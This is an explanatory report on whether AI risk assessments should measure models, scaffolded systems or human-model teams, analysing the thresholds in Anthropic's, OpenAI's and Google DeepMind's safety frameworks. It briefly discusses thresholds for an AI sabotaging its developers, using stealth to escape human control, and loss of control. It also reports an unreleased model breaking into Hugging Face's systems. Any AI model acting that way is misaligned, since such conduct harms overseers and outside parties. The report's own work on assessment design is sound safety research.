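# Models, systems or human-model teams: choosing what an AI risk assessment measures

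## Models, systems and teams: the three things a risk assessment can measure

An AI risk assessment is a structured attempt to find out whether and how an AI could contribute to serious harm, and how likely and how large that harm would be. The companies that build the most capable AI carry out these assessments, usually before a release, and so do government institutes and independent evaluators. Much of their work concerns dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that a malicious person could use to cause harm, such as finding security holes in software or guiding someone through work with a pathogen.

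An AI risk assessment can test a model by itself, the model together with the software and tools around it, or people working with either. The object tested is called the unit of analysis, and the assessor has to choose it early. Results for the three can differ. For example, a model may fail at a task alone, succeed with better tools, and still add little for a person who could have done the task with a search engine. Safety policies and laws often set a threshold, a stated level of capability, use or risk at which further duties apply, so the choice of unit can determine whether those duties apply.

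### One bug and three units

Suppose a program that sells train tickets charges some passengers twice, and somebody wants to find the faulty line of code.

A model is the trained network on its own. It consists of a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, called weights or parameters, and an architecture, which specifies how a computer combines those numbers with an input to produce an output. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives almost exactly this definition, based on a screening of 896 academic papers and a review of more than 80 policy, standards and technical documents. A language model that receives the ticket program as text can name a suspicious line, but it cannot run the program, open a second file or check whether its guess was right.

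Those abilities come from a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts, or lets it coordinate with copies of itself. With a scaffold, the model can search the ticket program's files, run a test purchase, read the error message and try again.

A system is the model as someone runs it, with its scaffold, tools, safeguards and inference budget (how much computing it may use while working on an answer). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines a system more simply as a setup that combines one or more models with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters, to make an application people can use.

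A human-model team is one or more people working on a task with a model or a system. A programmer who knows the ticket program might tell the system to look at the payment code first, notice that its proposed fix would break refunds, and ask for another.

Sun and colleagues distinguish the model from the system by counting a component as part of the model if it consists of trained parameters. A small adapter trained to adjust the weights is therefore part of the model. The standing instructions that a developer places before a user's request are not, and neither is a database that the system searches for documents. Some filters also have trained parameters, and Sun and colleagues count those as part of the model in some cases but class filters with the system elsewhere in the paper. Companies use the terms even more loosely, so readers can't rely on an assessment's title to tell which of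 the two it covers. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind kept the title "Model Card" for a Gemini 3 Pro document that also describes safety filtering in the product.

A model's score can change with the system around it, even when its weights stay the same. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, a model gets access to the project's code and a description of the fault, changes the code, and passes or fails according to automated tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold alone changed the result by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Both are older models, but the point does not depend on their age.

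Nor can an assessor measure a scaffold's contribution once and add it to every model's score. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, tried four scaffolds on three leading models and had coders rate 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffold had produced them. A scaffold meant to help users check the answers raised one model to the top of the rating scale and had no measurable effect on another. They write the general relation as

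B = f(M, S, C)

where B is the behaviour of the AI in use, M the model's weights, S the scaffold and C the context: who the users are, what the task is and who oversees it. Their illustration is a pair of medical assistants with identical weights. Asked about a drug interaction, one answers at once, while the other must first collect the patient's history, medicines and allergies. A test of M cannot tell the two apart unless S and C are fixed or make no difference. The paper is about alignment, roughly whether an AI behaves as people intend, but the argument applies equally to dangerous capabilities.

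### Elicitation, safeguards, uplift and baseline

A weak test result can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. For the ticket bug, they might reword the request, supply a debugger or allow fifty attempts instead of one. Testers cannot try everything, and according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), developers increasingly limit themselves to asking what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time.

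Safeguards, by contrast, are measures that prevent or limit harmful use, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its outputs or closing suspicious accounts. Testing with the safeguards off shows what the model could do if someone bypassed them, while testing with them on shows what the product will do for a user who has not bypassed them.

Uplift is how much better people perform with AI access than comparable people without it, and the baseline is whatever tools and help the comparison group has. If programmers with an AI take 20 minutes on average to find the ticket bug and those without take 50, the uplift is 30 minutes. But if the second group had no debugger or web search, much of that difference might reflect their poor tools.

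*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) shows that leading organisations use the word "uplift" differently. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, applies the term to bad actors attempting harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses it, and when it does, it means a change in performance from one version of a model to the next, with no people in the comparison. The same paper points out that many capability thresholds do not specify whether the human in the baseline already has AI help. Two assessors could therefore apply the same threshold, run sound tests and reach opposite verdicts.

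### What is measured, what triggers a duty and who bears it

People debating AI rules often conflate three things that a rule-maker can decide separately: the unit that the assessment measures, the trigger (the observable fact that brings a duty into force), and the duty-holder (the person or organisation that must then act).

The drafters of a rule about biological weapons might worry about what a novice could do with AI help. They could require a trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks, some with the AI and some without, which measures a human-model team. But a trial is slow, and a company needs to know beforehand whether the rule covers it. The drafters could therefore base coverage on a property of the model, applying the rule to any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing, which the company can check in its own records. The developer must then arrange the trial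 and act on its result. It will probably never meet a would-be attacker, but it can add safeguards or hold back a release.

Companies and lawmakers already mix the answers in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The developers were responding to a risk that came from people using their models. California's law SB 53 likewise places its duties on developers of the most advanced models, but it defines the catastrophic risk they must assess by what happens in the world. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises that definition as covering events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

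Rules that bind only a model's developer can miss the party at fault. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court faulted the app's makers rather than the underlying model because components the makers had added drew out the behaviour. Sun and colleagues therefore want regulation to specify what it regulates, which actor is responsible and how particular modifications trigger obligations.

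### Why narrow tests are easier to repeat and wide ones closer to the harm

A model's weights stay fixed, so an evaluator can repeat the same test next month. The evaluator can also score the answers automatically and compare the results with those of fifty other models. Tests with people are harder to repeat because participants differ in skill and get tired. Someone who has already found a bug also can't search for it again as if for the first time, so each repeat needs new recruits. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes further problems specific to AI, such as the company updating the model during the study or members of the comparison group secretly using AI. Even a well-run trial yields a finding about only one version of a model, one kind of task and one group of participants.

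*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling this trade-off by testing in three stages. The first uses cheap tests of the AI alone to screen for basic capability. The second uses stand-ins for people, including simulated users, which are quicker to test with than real users but probably understate human tiredness, bias and variety. The third, for systems close to deployment, uses trials with real participants because only these give full validity.

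Narrow tests are repeatable only to a degree. When Epoch AI put one model through a set of 198 science questions with different prompts and settings, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, though chance could explain that spread on such a short test. The choice of company hosting the model could affect scores more, since some hosts returned errors or cut answers short. Every model test also needs a prompt and a way to read the answer, so in practice it tests the simplest working system rather than the model alone. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) recommends evaluating the model, prompt and scaffold together, after finding that safety scores from direct use of a model did not carry over to scaffolded use.

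Bug-fixing shows what a narrow test leaves out. The evaluation organisation METR recruited four people who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would not accept many of the pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes to a program) that passed the benchmark's automated tests. The sample is small, with four reviewers covering 95 of the 500 problems, but maintainers, rather than automated tests, decide what goes into a project.

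In that case the narrow test made the AI look better than it was. With dangerous capabilities, a narrow test can either understate or overstate the risk. A person may supply the step a model lacks, which is why Kulveit and colleagues regard tests for dangerous capabilities as essentially team tests and warn that looking at the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risks. But a model can also do well on a test that omits the hard parts of a real attack, such as obtaining materials or evading an alert defender.

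### Harm as the product of technical and human parts

This reasoning leads to the sociotechnical view that harm arises from technical and human parts acting together, so an assessment has to examine them together. The idea comes from safety engineering, which once treated a system as safe if each component passed its checks. That approach fails where software and people interact freely. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to AI and proposes three layers of evaluation: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. In its example of misinformation, a capability test shows whether an AI produces false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading and how the application labels its output, and whether public knowledge suffers depends on factors such as how well fact-checking works.

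In the Knight Institute essay *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, Mulligan, Marda and Wang criticize current policy for focusing on models. They compare this focus to the response to Hurricane Katrina. The broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weakened public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. They recommend that assessors start with a harm and trace it back to its sources, using specific use cases as the unit of analysis.

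That advice is practical for a hospital or a welfare office, which knows what it is using the AI for. It is harder to follow for deliberate misuse, because attackers do not disclose how they plan to use the AI. There is also a case for concentrating on models. Few companies can afford to train the most capable ones, which, as Goemans and colleagues observe, has made those companies the main site of safety work, and one safeguard there can reach many users. Mulligan, Marda and Wang accept that model evaluations are necessary but deny that they are enough. Judging by the evidence from scaffolds and maintainers, they are right.

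Assessors still have to choose how widely to draw the system's boundary. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) treats an entire AI company as the sociotechnical system, because an AI working inside the company may be able to change the company's code and perhaps its own training. Risk modelling, which traces the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimates the probability and damage at each, has mostly used a narrower boundary. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, say they focus on AI systems rather than AI models because most risk modelling would assess the whole system, "including tools, scaffolding, and interfaces".

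That parenthesis omits people, but the risk model includes them elsewhere, as attackers with motives and as targets with stronger or weaker defences. Jackson and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. For example, a maintainer who finds the ticket bug repairs it, while a fraudster may use it to file false refund claims, though the AI's skill is the same in both cases. Human behaviour also limits how useful records of past incidents can be. As attackers adopt AI in ways that are hard to detect, data on attacks without it will become scarce, and estimating uplift may then require trials with recruited participants.

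## Stating the threat: who acts, with which tools, compared with what

Before recruiting participants for such a trial, an assessor has to know whose performance to measure, on what task and against what alternative. The assessor gets this from a threat scenario, which describes a path to harm by specifying the actor, the resources, the steps and the outcome. A threshold reduces the scenario to one sentence that a test result can meet or miss. The leading AI companies publish thresholds in their safety frameworks, and the wording often determines the unit of analysis before testing starts.

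### The five parts of a threshold

A testable threshold specifies an actor, the tools the actor has, a baseline, a task and the degree of human involvement. For the ticket program, a company might write:

> People with no programming training use the model in an ordinary coding tool for a week. They choose the target and leave the code to the AI. They succeed in stealing money through a flaw in a ticket seller's refund system at least 10 percentage points more often than similar people who have a search engine but no AI.

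Changing any one part of the threat statement changes the test. If the company replaces the untrained people with professional security testers, the comparison group may succeed nearly every time without AI. That leaves little room for uplift, so a model that crossed the original threshold may miss the new one. If the person only enters a goal and leaves the system to work alone, testers can run the system against a copy of the ticket site without participants. If the task is only to name the faulty line of code, they need just a model and a text prompt. The statement also needs a figure such as the 10 points, because without one no result would count as missing the threshold.

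The unit to assess depends mostly on how much people are involved. A threshold concerns a human-model team if people carry out steps or make decisions along the way, and a system if a person sets a goal and the AI does the rest. Thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cover both what an AI might help someone do and what it might do "on its own", sometimes in the same sentence.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

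Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first safety framework in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, contains four thresholds. For each, it lists what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, because the company does not promise to follow those recommendations on its own.

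Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers AI that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it with catastrophic results. The actor and the task are clear, and because people do the work, the unit of assessment is a human-model team. But Anthropic gives no baseline, so "significantly help" could mean more help than a library, a search engine or a rival's chatbot provides.

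Anthropic is much more exact about novel weapons. That threshold covers AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" now holding back new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Footnotes supply most of the other parts:

- The actor is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of top international programmes.
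- The missing expertise belongs to a small number of world-leading specialists, on the order of hundreds.
- The baseline is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.
- The task runs from designing the agent to dispersing it.

Only the tools stay vague, because "using the model" leaves open which software and equipment the team connects to it.

This wording dates from May 2026, and the July revision did not change it. In March 2025 Anthropic had added a threshold for capabilities that "could substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs", covering radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised the novel-weapons threshold again in May. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) briefly explains the May change as a way "to better track the threat model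 of concern".

The 2025 text was about a state programme and measured how much an AI improved its work, while the present text covers any well-resourced team and asks whether the AI can replace a particular kind of person. Suppose an AI makes every routine laboratory step a third faster but can't do the specialist's part. Under the 2025 wording, an assessor could have called that substantial uplift. Under the present wording it does not count, because the team still has to recruit the specialist, whereas an AI that supplies the specialist's judgement counts even if it makes no step faster. An assessor would therefore learn little about this threshold from a trial with novices, since the team in question already has trained scientists and lacks only the rarest skill.

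Anthropic's third threshold concerns AI that acts against its developers or users. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for pursuing goals on their own and for subterfuge, to the point where they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Reliance and access depend on how people use the AI, so the same weights could cross this threshold inside an AI company, where they might influence the training of their successors, and stay below it while answering customers' questions about train tickets. Anthropic's table accordingly has the heading "Capability or usage threshold". An assessor has to check permissions and working practices as well as test scores, and the unit of assessment is a system in a particular job. This threshold has no baseline either,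 although a human employee with the same access would be a natural one.

There are two ways to cross the last threshold, on automated research. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times their cost, which describes a system working without them. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation and looks likely to be self-reinforcing. This second test measures an entire research effort, including both people and machines, and the evidence is how fast the field's models improve.

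Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as double the usual rate. In its example, developers triple both the computing they use and the efficiency of their methods in a year, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, they would make two years' gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the progress of AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers, because twice the research effort need not produce twice the progress.

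The July revision dealt with the baseline. Suppose progress without AI help would have slowed from ninefold a year to threefold, and AI tools keep it at ninefold. A ninefold gain is two successive threefold gains, so the tools have doubled the rate compared with a world without them, though it is the same as in past years. Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, because it compares progress with the past as well as with the rate it would expect without AI, and a steady trend gives less reason to expect runaway improvement. That choice is defensible if the worry is runaway improvement, but it means AI could account for half of progress without the threshold being crossed.

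These difficulties predate the current wording. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier research threshold, but it conceded that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". By July, it was describing the new threshold as hard to turn into a measurement.

Anthropic has also withdrawn a threshold. Its first policy required stronger safeguards for AI that could copy itself and adapt without help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level first set, did not justify those safeguards. In the same revision it stopped applying the label "AI Safety Level" to models and used it only for sets of safeguards, which made it clearer what the company was grading.

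### OpenAI's two levels and the word "or"

OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each has a High level, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which also requires them during development. In the current version of its framework, dated April 2025, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of areas for further research.

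OpenAI's High threshold for biology comes close to stating the threat completely. A model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Novices are anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means that the help must change what they can achieve. The unit assessed is again a human-model team, and the obvious test is a trial with two groups of novices.

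A model can meet the Critical threshold in two ways. It may enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US government's most serious class, which includes anthrax and smallpox. Or, when connected to tools and equipment, it may be able to complete the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. Testing for the first requires scarce specialists, while testing for the second requires an automated laboratory instead.

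The Critical threshold for cybersecurity has the same structure. One clause covers "a tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The other covers a "model" that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal. A model can't carry out an attack without tools, so both clauses describe systems, but only the first mentions tools.

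OpenAI's later *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the company's first Critical rating, loses even that distinction because its list of conditions uses "the model" in both places. Elsewhere, the post notes that Astra has these abilities "with the right tools and access". OpenAI's testers presumably know what they ran, but a legislator who copied the shorter list would write a rule about weights that could not be applied by testing the weights alone.

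For AI research, a model reaches OpenAI's High level when it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. This threshold applies to a human-model team the size of a company. The Critical level can again be reached in two ways. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, and the lagging indicator is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The lagging indicator requires a fivefold speed-up, whereas Anthropic requires a doubling, though the two companies measure progress somewhat differently.

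OpenAI has a second document with thresholds in it. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* arranges risks in three tiers, and for biology and cybersecurity the upper two mostly repeat the High and Critical wording. Some of the differences affect a test:

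- In cybersecurity, Tier 2 adds an actor that the High level lacks: the model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations".
- In biology, Tier 1 covers models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines, while Tier 2 keeps the comparison with 2021. If Tier 1 refers to today's search engines, a model could fit both tiers at once, adding little to a current search and a lot to the tools of 2021.
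- The harm behind the tiers is smaller. The older framework is about thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer one includes single incidents above the much lower figures in California's SB 53, 50 deaths or $1 billion.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct or shut down an AI. The tiers for this risk compare the model with expert humans and involve no human attacker. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

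Manipulation has no tiers, and OpenAI had already removed persuasion from the older framework when it revised that framework in 2025, arguing that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, including limits on political campaigning, and on monitoring how people use released models. This moves the assessment from a model before release to a product in use.

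OpenAI is working on a replacement for its 2025 Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company announced that it would extend the framework to cover training as well as release. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the work as a rewrite already in progress. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still working on a framework for the safety evidence it wants before large training runs continue. No new version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December 2026. OpenAI had written in the 2025 version that it expected to update the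 document before any of its models became Critical, but it appears to have rated Astra under the old thresholds.

### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, most recently in April 2026. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which an AI without further safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies these levels to "frontier AI models or systems" but defines them by the capabilities "a model must possess". In testing, the company tries to add the scaffolding and computing that people are likely to use, so it also assesses systems they could build with the model. This practice is sensible, but the definition doesn't mention it.

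In Google DeepMind's framework, the actors for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are people or groups with low to medium resources. The April version added a lower level, called Tracked, with the same actors and the same kind of attack. A researcher at the policy institute GovAI points out in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the only difference is that one level refers to "significant" harm and the other to "severe" harm, and that Google does not explain where the line falls. Two competent assessors could therefore run the same trial and assign the result to different levels.

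Google also tracks whether a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation to escape control. A model reaches the threshold when human control "cannot be ruled out as being significantly undermined". The GovAI researcher calls this notably vague and asks which tests would settle it. Under this wording, a model could also reach the threshold because weak testing left its assessors unable to rule the danger out. That may be the right way to err when the danger is serious, as long as the company says whether it found an ability or only failed to rule one out.

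The levels for AI research cover models that can substantially accelerate or automate AI development. Google reasons that attackers may work harder than its testers to bring out a dangerous skill, but that nobody is likely to work harder than Google at using AI for AI research. It may therefore use its own rate of progress as evidence. It would then be assessing its staff together with their AI tools, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with theirs.

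The table uses this report's terms for the unit that each threshold's wording implies. Where a company writes "model" but describes something that needs tools, the table lists "system".

| Threshold | Who or what acts | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Human-model team |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | Well-resourced team without a top specialist | Human-model team |
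| Anthropic: high-stakes misalignment | AI with wide access that people rely on | System in a particular use |
| Anthropic: automated research | AI replacing all researchers, or the research effort as a whole | System, or company-sized team |
| OpenAI: biology, High | Novices | Human-model team |
| OpenAI: biology, Critical | An expert, or AI with laboratory equipment | Human-model team, or system |
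| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | Nobody named; AI automates operations | System |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | AI, with at most a goal from a person | System |
| OpenAI: AI research, High | Every OpenAI researcher | Company-sized team |
| OpenAI: AI research, Critical | A research agent, or the company as a whole | System, or company-sized team |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Tier 2 | Small organisations, with AI automating operations | Human-model team, or system |
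| OpenAI: loss of control | AI | System |
| Google DeepMind: chemical to nuclear weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Human-model team |
| Google DeepMind: stealth | AI | System |
| Google DeepMind: AI research | AI, or Google's researchers with AI | System, or company-sized team |

No row has the model alone as its unit, although all three companies use the word "model" throughout. A company can still use a cheap test of just the model as an early warning, but it can't conclude from the score by itself that a model has crossed any of these thresholds.

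### How the baseline can reverse a verdict

The thresholds also differ in what they compare the AI with. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, which means search engines, textbooks and software but no capable chatbot. Anthropic's 2023 baseline for novel weapons includes early chatbots, so help those chatbots could already give does not count. An assessor could also compare a new model with today's tools without AI, or with the best AI a rival already offers.

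In a hypothetical example, a company sets its threshold at a gain of 10 percentage points and runs a trial in which 20% of novices complete a harmless laboratory task with its new model.

| What the comparison group has | Its success rate | Gain with the new model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 5% | 15 points | Crossed |
| Today's tools without AI | 8% | 12 points | Crossed |
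| Today's best rival model | 16% | 4 points | Not crossed |

Every row has the same new model, task and novices, so a company could avoid the threshold just by choosing the last row.

Comparing a model with its rivals can also miss increases that build up over several releases. Suppose companies release four models in turn, and each adds 4 percentage points to novices' success rate, raising it from 5% to 9%, 13%, 17% and finally 21%. None of the four crosses a 10-point threshold when compared with its predecessor, even though the success rate has more than quadrupled. Compared with the fixed 2021 baseline of 5%, the third model crosses the threshold with a gain of 12 points.

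A fixed baseline becomes less informative with age. Once one model has crossed a threshold set against it, most later models will too, so the threshold stops distinguishing between them. The baseline also gets harder to recreate, because testers in 2026 who want to give people the internet of 2021 have to keep AI-written answers out of the search results. A company can deal with the first problem by adding a higher threshold. If it moved the baseline to a later date instead, help that once counted as dangerous would be treated as normal.

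### The dispute over marginal risk

The choice of a rival's model as the baseline rests on an argument about marginal risk, the risk that one developer's release adds to what would exist anyway. If anyone can already download a model that takes novices to 16%, withholding the new one prevents at most the last 4 points, and the public loses whatever good the new model would have done. Anthropic gave a related reason for its 2026 rewrite, arguing that if one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

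When a company compares its model with what attackers could do anyway, that baseline includes the models other companies have chosen to release. Suppose two companies each sell access to a model that raises novices' success rate from 8% to 20%. If either withdrew its model, attackers would switch to the other, so each company can truthfully say its own marginal risk is zero. Together, though, the two models have added 12 percentage points. Only a measurement against a baseline without either model shows this increase, and only a joint decision or a rule binding both companies would reverse it.

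The companies accept marginal arguments to different degrees. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. Fortune summarised this as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, but the framework also requires OpenAI to judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it ties OpenAI's standard to the rival's, so it is easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards.

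Before releasing a model that has reached a misuse level, Google DeepMind considers, among other things, the capabilities and protections of other public models. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few protections. It does not list this consideration for models that have reached its AI research levels.

Anthropic has the most demanding procedure. It must report the absolute risk of its models, and acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if its own share looks small. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", it must also publish a comparison with competitors, explain how that comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. Where the argument plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate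 oversight body, must join the chief executive in approving the report. This procedure lets outsiders see when the company is using the argument, though it doesn't make the argument sound.

All three frameworks mostly leave marginal risk out of the capability threshold and consider it later, when deciding on safeguards or release. This is the right order because whether an AI lets novices do something they could not do before depends on the AI and the novices, not on the market. Market conditions do affect whether withholding the AI would help, and they may change quickly if a rival tightens its safeguards or takes a product down. A company that counts rivals' products when setting the threshold may never record that the dangerous capability exists.

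The release decision should also account for what an attacker can actually get from the rival model. If the rival refuses most harmful requests, the 16% it scores with its safeguards off overstates what it offers an attacker. A provider can suddenly withdraw a hosted model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A new model that is no more capable than its rival still adds risk if it is cheaper, easier to use or available to many more people.

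### Checks for a badly stated threshold

An assessor who inherits a threshold can look for faults in it before spending money on a test.

- Look for the person. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity refers to removing "existing bottlenecks" without saying whose. A state agency and a teenager face different bottlenecks, so testers who choose the actor themselves also choose much of the result.
- Split any "or" that joins two units, and report on each half. If a company tests experts with a chatbot and finds nothing, it has not shown that the same model is safe with laboratory equipment attached. The remedies differ as well: checking who the users are helps against a malicious expert, while limits on what the AI can operate or order help against an automated laboratory.
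- Replace "the model" with a list of the software, equipment, computing and time that the actor would have. If nobody can write the list, nobody can repeat the test.
- Put a date on the baseline and say whether it includes AI.
- Turn "meaningful", "significant" and "substantial" into a number, or at least into a result that everyone agrees would be a miss, before the results come in.
- Ask when the answer will arrive. A threshold that requires several months of faster progress can confirm an acceleration, but the company will have lived through those months without the protections it calls for.

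A more precise threat statement can still describe the wrong threat. A threshold written for novices doesn't help if the likely attacker is a trained chemist, and one that specifies an exact task may miss an easier route to the same harm. Companies also have reasons to stay vague, since attackers can learn from a published number what is within reach, and publishing it ties the company to a test that may soon be out of date. Anthropic's repeated revisions show how quickly careful wording can need correction. But a company can keep the details of a test confidential and still publish who the attacker is, which tools they use, and whom they are compared with.

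OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity could then read: "A criminal group of up to five people, none of whom can write attack code, uses the model in the best publicly available agent software with $10,000 of computing. The group only chooses the targets, and in a month it breaks into at least three times as many reasonably protected company networks as it could with the tools of 2021." The numbers are placeholders, and a security specialist would probably dispute all of them. Testers would still know from this definition that they need the agent software and a set of practice networks, and that the people matter mainly for the comparison with 2021 tools.

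## Testing a model together with its tools and scaffold

Testers working from a threat statement such as "a criminal group with the best public agent software and $10,000 of computing" must still choose the software, the tools it connects to, the maximum length of each run and the number of runs. Each choice changes the system under test and can change the score.

### Settings that define the system

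Testers usually measure the length of a run in tokens, the words or fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. More tokens take more computing, which costs more money, so a limit on tokens also roughly limits spending.

| Setting | Effect on the score | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Allow steps that text alone cannot achieve, such as running code; a missing tool can hold the score at zero | Every tool, and any internet access |
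| Prompts | Clearer instructions and worked examples often raise it | The full text, and how many versions the testers tried |
| Number of attempts | More attempts raise the chance of at least one success | Success rate per attempt, number of attempts, and any feedback between them |
| Token budget | A larger budget raises it until the curve flattens | Scores at several budgets |
| Parallel instances | Help when short, separate tries can succeed; can hurt when a task needs one long run | Number of copies, how they share work, and their combined tokens |
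| Fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) | Can raise it on that task | Data and computing used, and the score before and after |
| Safeguards | Refusals and filters lower it, even if the model has the skill | Scores with safeguards off and on |

For a capability threshold, the main score should come from a test with safeguards off, because an automated test counts a refusal as a failure. The score with safeguards on matters later, when the company decides about release. Similarly, when a company assesses the gravest risks under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, the word "model" generally includes its most advanced versions with few or no safeguards.

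### Choosing settings to fit the attacker

Goemans and colleagues say a model's absolute ceiling is increasingly hard to determine. They instead propose a standard tied to a particular actor's resources and time, which gives testers a reason to stop. The EU code has a comparable requirement that signatories match their elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers and to the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

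Developers can match their elicitation effort to attackers' resources only if someone specifies those resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 75% for linking the two, but noted that the company could say more about what resources attackers would have. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) offers six headings for describing them: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

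Testers can turn most of these into test settings. If nobody in the criminal group can write attack code, the group will probably download a scaffold rather than build one. Its $10,000 limits how many tokens it can use. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so the group could afford about a thousand runs. Its lack of skill wouldn't stop it from using more tokens, since AISI points out that an operator needs no technical sophistication to raise the token budget.

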